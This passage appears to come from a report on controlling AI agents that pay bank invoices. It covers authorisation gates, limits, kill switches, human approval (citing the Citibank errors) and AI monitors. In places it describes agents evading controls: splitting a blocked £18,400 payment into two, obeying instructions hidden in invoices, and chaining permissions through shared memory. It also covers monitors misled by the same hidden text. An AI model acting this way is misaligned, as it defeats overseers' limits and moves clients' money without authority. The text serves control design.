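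In the IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) divide agent payments into three layers: intent, authorisation and settlement. They want language models confined to the first layer, because their answers can vary, and fixed rules in the other two. They add that only the enforcement of the rules is fixed, and that people still choose the limits and can choose them badly.

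Banks also use "gate" for a check before software goes live, but an authorisation gate runs every time an agent tries to act. Deloitte's *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* describes a release process that verifies that an agent has its approvals and then automatically sets up its access rights and logging.

### One request from start to finish

After reading the £6,200 invoice, the agent requests authorisation to pay it. The gate first identifies the agent by looking up its credential in a register that records the agent's purpose, its owner at the bank and whether anyone has suspended it.

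The gate then finds the mandate in which the wholesaler delegated authority to this agent. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) identifies no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent's acts count as those of a legal person. The mandate must therefore be traceable to a company or person who is accountable for the payment.

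The request lists the action, the payee's account, the amount, the currency and the invoice number in fixed fields. Malka Sprung's working paper accompanies *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, GOLDAi's response to the FSB's consultation. The paper calls for each fact in a request to be labelled by its origin, because a figure that a model extracted from a document is not yet verified. If the agent reports that the clerk approved a payment by phone, for example, the gate should ignore the claim and look for the approval in the bank's own records.

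Next, the gate collects the current policy and facts, such as the supplier list, the balance and what the agent has already paid today. It can then allow the payment, deny it, hold it until a missing fact arrives, or escalate it to a person with the authority to decide. If it allows the payment, it issues a token, a short-lived credential that works once and only for this payment. In pseudocode:

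```
authorise(request):
    agent   = entry in the register for this credential
    mandate = the client's current delegation to this agent
    facts   = policy, supplier list, balance, sanctions result

    if agent or mandate is missing, expired or suspended:  DENY
    if request.action is not in mandate.actions:           DENY
    if this invoice is already paid or reserved:           DENY
    if any fact is missing or out of date:                 HOLD
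    if balance is too low or a sanctions name may match:   HOLD
    if request.payee is not on the supplier list:          ESCALATE
    if request.amount > mandate.payment_limit:             ESCALATE

    in one indivisible step:
        if paid_today + reserved + request.amount > mandate.daily_limit:
            ESCALATE
        reserved = reserved + request.amount

    ALLOW, with a token for this exact request (60 seconds, one use)

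execute(request, token):
    if token is genuine, current, unused, unrevoked and matches request:
        mark token as used
        pay, then move the amount from reserved to paid_today
    else:
        refuse
```

Each outcome in capitals ends the check and produces a record of the request, the facts, the rules version, the decision and the reason. An auditor can later rerun the decision from that record. If a token expires unused, the gate releases the reserved amount. If the payment system does not confirm whether a payment went out, the gate should keep the reservation until somebody finds out, or the agent may pay the same invoice again.

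Similarly, the check for paid invoices matters because a single-use token stops anyone from using the same permission twice, but it doesn't stop an agent that processes an invoice twice from requesting a second token.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) defines such a function more formally. The function must return a decision for every valid request, always return the same decision for the same inputs, and decide without using a language model. It denies a request if the agent's identity is invalid or the policy is unavailable. No action can run without permission, and every decision produces a signed log entry.

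### Twelve payments of £9,000

Suppose the wholesaler responds to the misread £18,400 invoice by cutting the agent's limit from £25,000 to £10,000 per payment. The gate would now send that mistake to a person. But the agent might misread an annual contract with a monthly charge of £9,000 as twelve invoices due today. Each payment is under £10,000, so the gate would allow all twelve, and £108,000 would leave the account.

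A daily limit of £50,000 stops most of this. After five payments the total is £45,000, and the gate blocks the sixth because it would bring the total to £54,000. The remaining £5,000 is available for smaller invoices.

The daily limit works only if the gate reserves the amount of each approved payment before it considers the next request. Software can send twelve requests within a fraction of a second. If the gate compares each request with the total already paid, and no payment has yet gone out, it calculates £0 plus £9,000 twelve times and allows all twelve. The pseudocode therefore checks the total and reserves the amount in one indivisible step. If the gate runs on several servers, they must all share that total.

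The daily limit should cover any 24-hour period, because a total that resets at midnight would let the agent pay £45,000 at 23:59 and another £45,000 two minutes later. The limit should apply to the account as well as to each agent, since three agents with £50,000 each could otherwise spend up to £150,000 of the wholesaler's money in a day.

A daily limit can also block legitimate payments. If the wholesaler owes twelve suppliers £9,000 each at the end of the month, seven of them have to wait until a person approves the payments or raises the limit for that day.

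### Narrow access, separate roles and automatic stops

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access it needs for its task. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and submit payment requests for one account, but not to see the payroll, edit the supplier list or hold a payment password. The unauthorised £31,000 payment went through because the agent had wider access than it needed.

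Under separation of duties, nobody can both start and approve the same transaction. The gate applies this principle to software by letting the model propose a payment while other programs authorise and make it. The principle should also cover the staff who manage the agent, so that an employee who edits its prompt can't also raise its limit. Using a second language model as the approver gives weaker separation, since both models may misread the same invoice. In Huyut's simulated bank, adding a copy of the model as a reviewer cut violations by only about a third.

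A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given time. It complements the daily value limit, particularly for actions that cost nothing by themselves. For example, an agent could email every supplier 50 times without reaching the daily value limit.

A circuit breaker suspends an agent automatically when some measurement crosses a set level, and the agent stays suspended until a person restarts it. Suppose the invoice agent makes 50 requests a day and the gate normally escalates 2% of them, or one a day on average. The bank sets the breaker to trip at five escalations in a day. If requests are independent, chance alone would trip it on about one day in 300. If a software update raised the escalation rate to 20%, the breaker would trip on 98% of days. The breaker would suspend the agent even though the gate had stopped all five requests. This is useful because whatever caused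 the escalations may also be causing errors that the gate can't recognise.

An agent's kill switch should act on the gate and the payment service, so that it works even if the agent doesn't stop when instructed. It also has to revoke permissions already granted, and the payment service has to check for revocation at the moment it pays. Otherwise, an agent holding 20 unused tokens for payments of £2,000 each could still send £40,000 after somebody presses the switch.

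The FSB's June consultation included kill switches and dual authorisation of financial transactions among its controls for agents. However, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response from the vendor Certavixx Technologies, points out that none of the FSB's case studies showed anyone using a kill switch, even in a test.

### A gate tested on 48 synthetic cases

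*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* describes a prototype of this kind of gate that Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) built and tested at University College London. The paper's central idea is that a model's conclusion, however good, should never by itself authorise an action. The agent must write each proposal in a fixed format that includes its own identity and mandate, the policy version and the exact economic terms.

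If the gate approves the proposal, it issues a token. The program that carries out the action then applies this rule:

Execute(I, t) = 1 ⟺ Verify(τ) = 1 ∧ Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1 ∧ t < t_exp ∧ Unused(n) = 1

Here I is the proposal, t the current time, τ the token, t_exp the token's expiry time, and n a number that can be used only once. The hash h(I) is a short code calculated from the proposal, and it changes if any detail of the proposal changes. All four conditions must hold. If a fault swaps two digits of the supplier's account number after the gate has approved the payment, the hash no longer matches the token and the payment fails.

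The prototype covered four areas of finance: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. For each area, Gong and colleagues wrote two valid requests, nine unauthorised ones and one case in which the payment succeeded but the purchased service never arrived. They ran all 48 cases through three designs. In the direct design, the agent could act without any independent check. In the prompt-policy design, the software that runs the agent made the common checks beforehand but issued no token. The third design used the separate gate.

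| Cases | Accepted: direct | Accepted: prompt policy | Accepted: separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too high, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Outdated policy or injected instructions | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Permission used a second time | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
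| All unauthorised requests | 36 of 36 | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Valid requests | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The totals are less precise than they look, because every type of unauthorised request had the same result in all four areas. The figure of 20 of 36 means that the prompt-policy design lacked a defence against five of the nine types. That design was the researchers' own, and a bank that added a check on the policy version would do better. The researchers acknowledge that rates of exactly 0% or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either compulsory or absent. The prototype did not use a live language model, so the results don't show how often a real agent would propose an unauthorised payment.

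The test is more useful for explaining why the prompt-policy design failed. Even a careful check before the action can't detect a later change of recipient. Someone has to check again at the moment of payment, and the token makes that possible.

The eight valid requests provide very little evidence of how often the gate would block genuine work. Even if they had been a random sample of real requests, passing all eight would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a wrongful block rate of up to 31%.

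The separate gate also kept more complete records, filling in all 13 fields that the researchers wanted in each one, compared with five for the direct design and seven for the prompt-policy design. In the four cases where the purchased service never arrived, both simpler designs marked the job complete, while the separate gate left it open for somebody to resolve.

The prototype did not test delay, stolen keys, how quickly a revocation takes effect or simultaneous requests, so it does not show whether the gate would correctly handle twelve payments of £9,000 arriving at once.

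Gong and colleagues also examined 1,700 transactions on a public blockchain, of which 1,193, worth about $471 in total, fitted their pattern for one kind of pre-authorised payment. Anyone could verify the payer, the recipient and the amount, but not whether an institution had approved the payment or whether the buyer received anything. The researchers concede that a blockchain adds less when one institution controls all the systems involved, as a bank mostly does for its own invoice agent.

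Much of the rest is argument. They recommend that each agent have a named human owner and limits that follow from the board's risk appetite, and they compare their design with central bank projects. None of this tests whether the owner is competent or the limits are sensible. They leave model validation to the second line of defence and audit to the third.

### Approving reusable capabilities

*Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) extends model-risk management to what an agent does while it runs. The paper is dated 13 April 2026, four days before the US agencies excluded agents from their model-risk guidance. An American bank could still adopt the framework voluntarily.

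The framework is meant to avoid having to validate every agent from scratch. A bank would divide its agents' work into capabilities, each a limited set of actions with defined tools, constraints and evidence requirements. The invoice agent might combine three: reading an invoice, matching it to a supplier and requesting a payment. The bank would test each capability once, list it in a catalogue and reuse the evidence whenever another agent needs the same capability.

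The bank can rely on this evidence for a new agent unless the agent has more autonomy or authority than earlier ones, could do more harm, is more exposed to outside inputs, or makes mistakes that are harder to reverse. Suppose the bank first tested invoice reading for a tool that produces spending reports, and accepted an error rate of 1%. When a payment agent uses the same capability, errors can cause incorrect payments, so the bank has to decide again whether 1% is acceptable, although it already knows the error rate and has the test cases.

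At runtime, the bank also controls the order of the agent's steps. It defines a set of states and the actions allowed from each state. A governance decision is a function f: S × Θ → {0, 1}, where S is the set of states and Θ is the set of thresholds. The result is yes or no, and is always the same for the same state and thresholds.

Szpruch and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that drafts a memo for a credit committee. It retrieves a company's accounts, calculates ratios, writes the draft and, after human approval, releases the memo. The rules contain no step from an unapproved draft to release. A chat message saying that the committee approved the memo verbally has no effect, because only an authenticated approval record can move the memo to the next state. Accounts that are 26 months old fail a rule that limits their age to 18 months. When the agent writes a ratio as 2.82, a separate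 calculator finds that it should be 1.82.

These figures are invented examples. Szpruch and colleagues claim that the design eliminates whole classes of failure, but they report no experiment, no count of errors caught and no measurement of the work saved. How much work the design saves depends on whether banks need far fewer distinct capabilities than uses, as they expect. That seems plausible for reading documents and looking up records, but less so for specialised work. Heads of model risk from several large banks commented on earlier drafts, which suggests that they see the problem as real but is not evidence that the solution works.

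Some of the rules also rely on scores between 0 and 1 for how well an agent's work agrees with verified knowledge and how strong the evidence for a result is. Applying a fixed threshold to an uncertain score still leaves the decision uncertain, as with fraud scores. Szpruch and colleagues reject using language models as the main way to assess these qualities and want exact checks wherever possible. Exact checks work well for ratios and dates, but a paragraph about a company's prospects seems harder to score reliably.

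The framework has four risk tiers, numbered in the opposite direction from the OCC's. An agent that makes payments autonomously belongs in Tier 4, the highest. In this tier, an agent may act only with explicit permission, one component must approve each action and another must execute it, and any violation stops the agent immediately. The framework also requires rollback, which is difficult for a payment that the recipient can spend within seconds.

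Under the framework, the bank monitors patterns of behaviour as well as individual actions. Suppose an agent used to ask for help with 4% of invoices and now asks for help with 1%. Szpruch and colleagues call this change orchestration drift. They would have the bank investigate because the agent no longer behaves as it did when the bank tested it, even though it may have broken no rule and may have improved.

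The UCL prototype has better evidence than the capability framework, though on a narrower problem. It checks one exact action just before execution, but doesn't give a bank a way to approve each new agent without repeating all the work done for the first. The capability framework addresses that problem, but it describes no credential that ties an approval to the exact payment, so a payment changed after approval could still be executed unless the bank adds one. A bank could reasonably use the framework's capability catalogue to decide what each agent may do, and the UCL prototype's token to enforce those limits.

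### What a reliable gate needs

Every route to the payment system has to pass through the gate. Sprung lists routes a bank might forget, including scheduled batch jobs, message queues, vendors' connections and staff workarounds, and argues that covering 99% of them is not enough if the last 1% can move money. Testers can check for gaps by trying to pay by each route without a token. The bank can also compare the gate's records with the account's transactions. If the agent made 1,000 payments last month and the gate allowed 996, four payments bypassed the gate.

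The policy must be correct. Sprung notes that writing a rule in code is itself an interpretation, and that a gate with a faulty rule will make the same error every time. For example, a limit meant to be £10,000 but written without a currency check would allow a payment of 9,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is worth more than £18,000. Even a well-written policy can permit a mistaken payment.

The gate's data have to be current. If the wholesaler removes a supplier at 10:00 because it suspects fraud, and the gate refreshes its copy of the list every hour, the agent could keep paying that supplier until 11:00. Someone who can manipulate the data or documents that a gate relies on can make it approve the wrong action.

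Finally, the gate has to fail safely. For payments, this normally means that no money goes out while the gate is down. But Sprung warns that refusing every action whenever something is uncertain can harm customers, cause outages and tempt staff to bypass the gate. The safe response depends on the action, so while the gate is down the invoice agent could keep sorting invoices without paying them.

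Gong and colleagues want banks to define a manual route in advance, with its own approvers, and to add its results to the gate's records. If staff pay £30,000 by hand during an outage and nobody adds it to the day's total, the agent can still spend its full £50,000 daily limit afterwards.

Sprung has a commercial interest in these arguments as GOLDAi's founder and has applied for a patent on parts of the design. GOLDAi's software passed 22 automated checks, such as whether it refuses a requester it cannot identify. Sprung presents this as proof that such a system can be built, but does not claim it outperforms other designs.

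### Delay, wrongly blocked work and live use

A check against a fixed table of rules takes microseconds. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), checks that also consider an agent's task, the origin of its data and its earlier actions may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If each check took 200 milliseconds, a task with 100 actions would take 20 seconds longer. That delay hardly matters when an agent is paying an invoice due next week, but it could be too long when an agent is answering customers while they wait.

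Banks could give familiar, low-risk actions a quick check and reserve the full one for anything new or risky. They could also store and reuse earlier decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that skipping checks on minor actions, or reusing decisions after circumstances have changed, creates gaps in the control. For example, a stored decision to allow payments to a supplier has to expire as soon as the wholesaler removes that supplier from the list.

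The larger cost is probably staff time. If the agent makes 200 payment requests a day and the gate escalates 3% of the genuine ones, staff have about six to review, which takes an hour at ten minutes each. If the gate escalates 15%, review takes five hours, so automating the payments has created most of a full-time job. Sprung expects gates to shift work towards maintaining rules and checking routes rather than remove it, but nobody has yet tested this.

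*Sapien* (2026) describes a system that reduces interruptions by returning a blocked action to the agent to correct and retry. This suits clerical errors, such as a missing invoice number or a badly formatted date, but is riskier when the agent has exceeded its authority. An agent blocked from paying £18,400 because its limit is £10,000 might try two payments of £9,200 instead. A bank could return clerical errors to the agent, refer breaches of authority to a person, and apply the payment limit to the total paid on each invoice.

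In *Sapien*, a language model also writes a separate policy for each task before the agent starts work. For the invoice agent, the policy might allow only payments on the three invoices that arrived this morning, which is much tighter than a standing limit. Because the model could write the policy wrongly, it would be safer if the policy could only narrow the authority that the wholesaler approved.

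There is still little evidence from banks. Sprung cites a financial-crime agent that FIS, a banking-software company, and Anthropic were developing with BMO and Amalgamated Bank in 2026. Amalgamated said that human investigators would keep the authority to decide on suspicious activity reports, so in that pilot the agent prepares cases and people act on them. Sprung accepts that the announcements don't establish how such systems perform in mature use. In April 2026, Davidovic and Tourpe described the adoption of agents in payments as early and limited.

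Many firms in the UK survey had agents that could act within predefined rules, but the published summaries don't show whether a separate gate or only a prompt enforces those rules. A bank that runs a gate could greatly improve the evidence by publishing how many requests it stopped, how many of those were genuine, and how many payments reached the account without passing through the gate.

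## Human approval before execution

When a gate escalates an AI agent's payment, a person has to decide whether the money goes out. Banks have an old rule for such decisions, called "four eyes" or dual control. One employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) approves it.

The maker-checker rule protects better against theft than against mistakes. A dishonest maker needs an accomplice, and looking for one is risky. A mistake gets through if the checker is in a hurry or misunderstands the payment in the same way as the maker.

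An AI agent usually takes the role of maker. In its June 2026 draft guidance, the FSB listed human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions above a certain value, and suggested that a person rather than the agent should operate the payment system. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version, published in October, asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also drops the draft's advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

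Dropping that phrase seems right for this rule in particular, because a bank that thought of its agent as an employee could count the agent as the first pair of eyes and a clerk as the second. Only one person would then check a payment that two people used to check.

### Citibank and Revlon's lenders, 2020

Two mistakes at Citigroup show how several people can approve the same wrong transaction. Neither involved AI.

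In 2020 Citibank was the administrative agent for a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to send them $7.8 million of interest, but it also sent them the entire outstanding principal, about $894 million of its own money, according to midpage (2022), a legal research service. The principal wasn't due until 2023.

The trial court's opinion of February 2021 explains how this happened. The simplest way to enter the payment in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to record it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff would then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that the money stayed in the bank. To do this, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, "front", "fund" and "principal", but the maker entered it only in "principal".

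Citibank required three people for a payment like this: a maker, a checker and a senior approver. All three believed, contrary to the bank's manual, that the "principal" field was enough. The approver looked at the entry and replied that the principal was going to the wash account. Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but not the amount. Because $7.8 million was supposed to leave, a correct payment would have triggered the same warning, so it gave the staff no reason to stop. Showing that about $900 million was leaving would have been far more useful.

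More attention might not have helped these three people, because they misunderstood how the software worked. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of wrong payments through inattention, independently of the others. Three reviewers would together miss only 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of wrong payments look correct to every reviewer because of a quirk in the software, and that the 10% rate applies to the rest. One reviewer then misses 14.5% of all wrong payments, two miss about 6% and three miss 5.1%. The second reviewer is worth having, but the third adds very little.

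Citibank found the error the next day and recovered about $385 million by asking for it back. Ten asset managers kept roughly $500 million. The trial court sided with them, but an appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022, as East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022) reported. Citibank settled with all ten that December, 28 months after the error, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020), a case page with later updates.

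### The $81 trillion credit, 2024

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that an employee had entered the payment on a rarely used backup screen, where the amount field already contained 15 zeros that the employee was supposed to delete.

A payments employee at Citigroup and a second official who had to check the transaction both missed the error before the bank processed it the next day, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances (Fortune, 2025) and caught the error 90 minutes after processing. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

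The first two people looked at the payment, while the third looked at its effect on the accounts. Reviewing different information can catch an error that a second look at the same screen misses. With the invoice agent, a clerk who sees only the agent's summary, "Pay £18,400 to the usual supplier", has nothing to compare the amount with. If the clerk also sees the original invoice for £1,840.00 and the purchase order, they can spot the misplaced decimal point.

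Almost any hard limit on the amount would have stopped this error without human judgement, because the credit was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets. Shibu (2025) reports in *Citigroup Mistakenly Credited a Customer with $81 Trillion Instead of $280* that Citigroup called it an inputting error and said a payment of that size would not have gone through anyway. That may well be true of a payment to another bank, but the credit did reach the customer's account. The error was also not isolated. An internal report counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion in the year, according to Lang (2025) in *Bank error in your favor*.

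The approval step failed in both cases, and the difference in harm came mostly from where the money was when somebody noticed the error. Citigroup could reverse an entry in its own books within hours, but once Revlon's lenders had received the money, it could only ask them to return it.

### Forty-eight seconds per payment

In an eight-hour day, an employee who approves 600 payments proposed by AI agents has an average of 48 seconds for each, or 42 seconds if the day includes an hour of breaks.

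To check a payment properly, an employee has to open the invoice, find the purchase order and compare the account numbers. If this takes four minutes, 600 payments need 40 hours of work, which is five employees working eight hours each without a break. The bank may have bought the agent to avoid employing people for this work.

Errors are also rare. If the agent gets 0.5% of 600 payments wrong, the employee sees about three bad ones. An employee who approved all 600 without opening an invoice would be right 99.5% of the time and finish sooner. The trader who overrode Citigroup's long list of warnings in 2022 had probably also learned that most warnings don't matter.

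The FSB's draft suggests rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions and investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. A high approval rate may only mean that the agent is accurate, so the bank would need to plant errors in the queue to find out whether reviewers are checking its recommendations.

### Experiments on reviewers

Experiments outside banking show that people can improve on an AI system's work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants checked whether case files met the legal requirements for a default judgment, which is a court ruling against a party that never responded to a lawsuit. Some participants received recommendations from an AI tool. Those who didn't performed worse than the tool on every requirement. Assisted reviewers generally did better than either the tool or unassisted reviewers, and they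 caught most of the tool's mistakes. However, they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted reviewers got right.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) had people answer quiz-style questions in teams with AI systems. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters if they had taken the best AI on the team for each question. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' proposals. So people who rarely overrule an AI may still be contributing, though some participants also gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

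Older studies of criminal justice are less encouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2019 experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, people with advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. On balance, their changes to the algorithm's recommendations made the results worse.

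One plausible reason for the difference is that reviewers can check some answers directly but must predict others. A court reviewer can open the file to see whether it contains a document, but can only estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Approving an invoice payment is more like checking the file, provided the approver has the invoice. Judging whether a borrower will default is more like predicting reoffending, and a loan officer who often overrules a well-tested credit score may be making decisions worse. Neither comparison shows how accurately a tired employee reviews payments after hundreds in one day.

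A bank could use the designs of two loan-approval experiments to test how AI advice affects its reviewers' decisions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants first judged a loan application alone, then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation and could change their minds. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) assigned each participant to one of six displays. One had no AI, one gave the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and four added different kinds of explanation. The advice was sometimes deliberately wrong.

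A bank could test its own reviewers on 100 past cases with known answers. Suppose they get 70 right alone. After seeing the AI's advice, they correct 18 of their mistakes and abandon 5 right answers, which brings them to 83. If the AI alone gets 88, its advice has helped the reviewers, but they still do worse than the AI would without them. The bank would then have to change what the reviewers see, or stop asking them to review this kind of case.

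### Choosing what a person approves

A bank can use the same reviewer in several ways. The figures below are based on 600 payments a day, 30 of them above the approval limit, and four minutes per check.

| Arrangement | Daily work | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 40 hours | Small numbers of irreversible actions | Reviewers stop reading as volume grows |
| Approve above a limit | 2 hours | Irreversible payments of very unequal size | Smaller errors pass |
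| Check a random 5% | 2 hours | Measuring the error rate; actions the bank can undo | Most individual errors pass |
| Watch, with power to stop | One person at all times | Frequent actions the bank can undo | Some harm occurs before the person reacts |

Human approval before execution is the natural choice for irreversible actions, and requiring it only above a limit keeps it feasible at high volume. However, if the limit is on the payment amount, the approval gate compares it with the figure the agent supplied, which may be wrong. If the limit is £10,000 and the agent reads an £18,400 invoice as £1,840, no person reviews the payment, although the supplier will complain about being underpaid. If the agent misreads the account number on a £9,000 invoice, no person reviews that payment either, and the money goes to a stranger. The bank should therefore also require approval for other risky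 features, such as a new payee or a changed account number.

Sampling is unlikely to stop any particular error. If 3 of the 600 payments each day are wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 14% chance of including any of them. Over 20 working days, that chance rises to about 95%, so the bank would probably learn within a month that its agent makes mistakes, but about 60 wrong payments would have gone out by then.

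A person who monitors an agent and can stop it limits how long a fault lasts. This works well when the agent sorts invoices or drafts replies, because staff can redo the work, but an instant payment may be impossible to recover by the time the person has read the alert.

According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warns in its final report that new tools or prompts can change what agents do. A bank should therefore review its choice whenever an agent gets either.

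People can also approve the rules instead of the individual actions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a large bank, one of the FSB's case studies, whose infrastructure monitors more than 80 million signals a day for fraud. An AI agent proposes new detection rules, and analysts approve each one before it goes live. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier, and the bank attributes some of the fall to the system. The comparison can't show how much the analysts' approval contributed. Approving rules is still a sensible use of analysts' time, because they can spend an hour on a rule that will affect thousands of payments. If they miss a bad rule, it will affect thousands of payments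 as well, though they can withdraw it.

### AI that monitors AI

Some of an agent's work is too fast or too detailed for any of these arrangements. If an agent takes 40 steps per invoice, 600 invoices a day produce 24,000 steps, and a person who spent ten seconds on each step would need almost 67 hours. The FSB's draft therefore accepts that monitoring may sometimes have to be continuous or done by another AI system, with people responding to its alerts. The Asian Banker reports that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, found some of its members experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems.

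The invoice example shows the attraction. Suppose the agent gets 6 of 600 daily payments wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of errors while wrongly flagging 2% of good payments. The monitor would raise about 17 alerts a day and miss, on average, fewer than one wrong payment. One person could check the alerts properly in little more than an hour.

However, this assumes that the monitor's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If both use the same language model, a faint decimal point in the invoice, or text that an attacker has hidden there, may mislead both. If the monitor misses three of the six errors for this reason but still catches 90% of the rest, it lets through 3.3 errors a day instead of 0.6. It then catches 45% of the errors, although the bank may have bought it because it caught 90% in a test. The Revlon approvals had the same weakness, though the second and third reviewers there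 were people rather than software.

The objection is a good reason to distrust a monitor's advertised accuracy, but a monitor that catches 45% of errors is better than a clerk who approves payments without reading them. A monitor that uses another vendor's model may catch more if the two models make different mistakes, but the bank would have to measure whether they do. Giving the monitor different information is probably more reliable. For example, an ordinary program that compares each payment with the purchase order can't misread the invoice because it doesn't use it.

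Banks should also test the monitor on errors the agent has made, since invented ones may be easier to catch. They can collect these from their random samples and from suppliers' complaints. They need a fair number, because a monitor that catches 9 errors in a test of only 10 could plausibly have a true catch rate below 60%.

The FSB's draft leaves ultimate accountability with institutions and individuals even when machines do most of the monitoring. The accountable person will not have seen most of the payments, but they can reasonably answer for the agent's limits, the tests of its monitor and the decision to keep it running. They therefore need the authority to change all three.

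## Failures that fall between model oversight and action controls

An AI agent's output can be right or wrong, and its action can be inside or outside its delegated authority, which gives four cases. For the wholesaler's invoice agent, which may pay up to £25,000 to suppliers on an approved list, they might be:

| | Action inside delegated authority | Action outside delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
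| Output right | The agent reads a £6,200 invoice correctly and pays a listed supplier. No control should stop it. | The agent reads a £31,000 invoice correctly and tries to pay an unlisted supplier. The gate should stop it before the money leaves. |
| Output wrong | The agent reads £1,840.00 as £18,400 and pays a listed supplier. Validation should show before launch how often this happens. A check against the purchase order could stop the payment, and otherwise the accounts team may find it afterwards. | The agent reads £3,400.00 as £34,000 and tries to pay a listed supplier. The gate should stop it before the money leaves. |

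The £18,400 payment is the hardest to catch because validators assess error rates. If they accept an agent that misreads one invoice in a thousand, they know that some payments like this will go out but can't predict which ones.

The £34,000 payment is easy to stop but easy to misdiagnose, because the gate escalates it for exceeding the limit and the clerk therefore sees a limit problem. A busy clerk may approve it as an exception. Even if the clerk notices the misreading and rejects the payment, the validators won't know unless somebody tells them. If the payments team files the case under "over limit", the bank's records will understate how often the model is wrong.

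### Failures outside the table

A permitted payment can go to the wrong company even when the agent reads the invoice correctly. Suppose the approved list includes both Harlow Packaging and Harlow Packing, and the agent picks the wrong one. The payment is within every limit, and the amount matches the purchase order. A payee-name check also passes, because the agent took the name and the account number from the same wrong record. A validator who scored the agent on five fields would give it four out of five, even though the whole payment went to the wrong company. The gate could catch the error by comparing the payee, as well as the amount, with the purchase order. Otherwise the error may go unnoticed until the unpaid supplier sends a reminder a month later.

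An AI system can mislead a client without taking any action that needs authorisation. For example, a client asks the bank's chatbot whether an overseas payment carries a fee, and the chatbot wrongly says it doesn't. When the client sends the payment, it passes the gate because nothing is wrong with the payment itself. The National Law Review reports that the OCC lists false statements about fees, interest rates, account status and bank policies as possible causes of legal liability and customer harm. It suggests controls such as limiting what a system may tell customers automatically and requiring verification when the stakes are higher.

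A bank could treat a price quotation as an action. The chatbot would request the fee, and ordinary software would look it up and insert it into a fixed sentence. The chatbot could still add "you won't pay anything extra", so staff would need to check a sample of conversations.

An agent can also do harm just by reading a file. If the invoice agent opens the payroll file while looking for a supplier's address, no money moves and its invoice readings stay accurate. Tighter access rights could have prevented this, and the only evidence of it is in the access log.

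*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes failures in which individually valid permissions combine into an unauthorised chain. Suppose one agent may read the payroll but not send emails, and another may email suppliers but not read the payroll. If they share a memory store, the first can save a salary there and the second can email it to a supplier. A tester who checked each agent against its own permissions would find nothing wrong. The paper therefore recommends mapping the memory, data, tools and models that agents share.

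### Changes that only one team notices

While the wholesaler's clerk is on holiday, somebody gives the invoice agent access to a second account, and nobody revokes that access afterwards. The model hasn't changed, so the validators receive no notice and their results still hold, but the agent can now make a decimal-point error in either account.

Mayer Brown recommends putting any expansion of an agent's access, integrations or autonomy through change control. Access matters even if the agent never uses it. An agent with access to a second account might ignore it for a year, then follow an instruction hidden in an invoice to pay from it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares dormant permissions with an undrawn credit line, which a bank has to count as partly drawn because borrowers use it when they get into trouble.

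A vendor's update can change the model without changing its permissions. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first, while the third and fourth each agreed with the first on 29 of the 32 cases (about 91%). Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The third and fourth releases departed from the first on different cases, so the steady agreement rate concealed changes in individual decisions.

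Three cases are too few to estimate a rate, and Han points out that a changed decision may be better than the original. But the staff who manage access rights would have had no reason to look, because the agent's credentials and limits had not changed.

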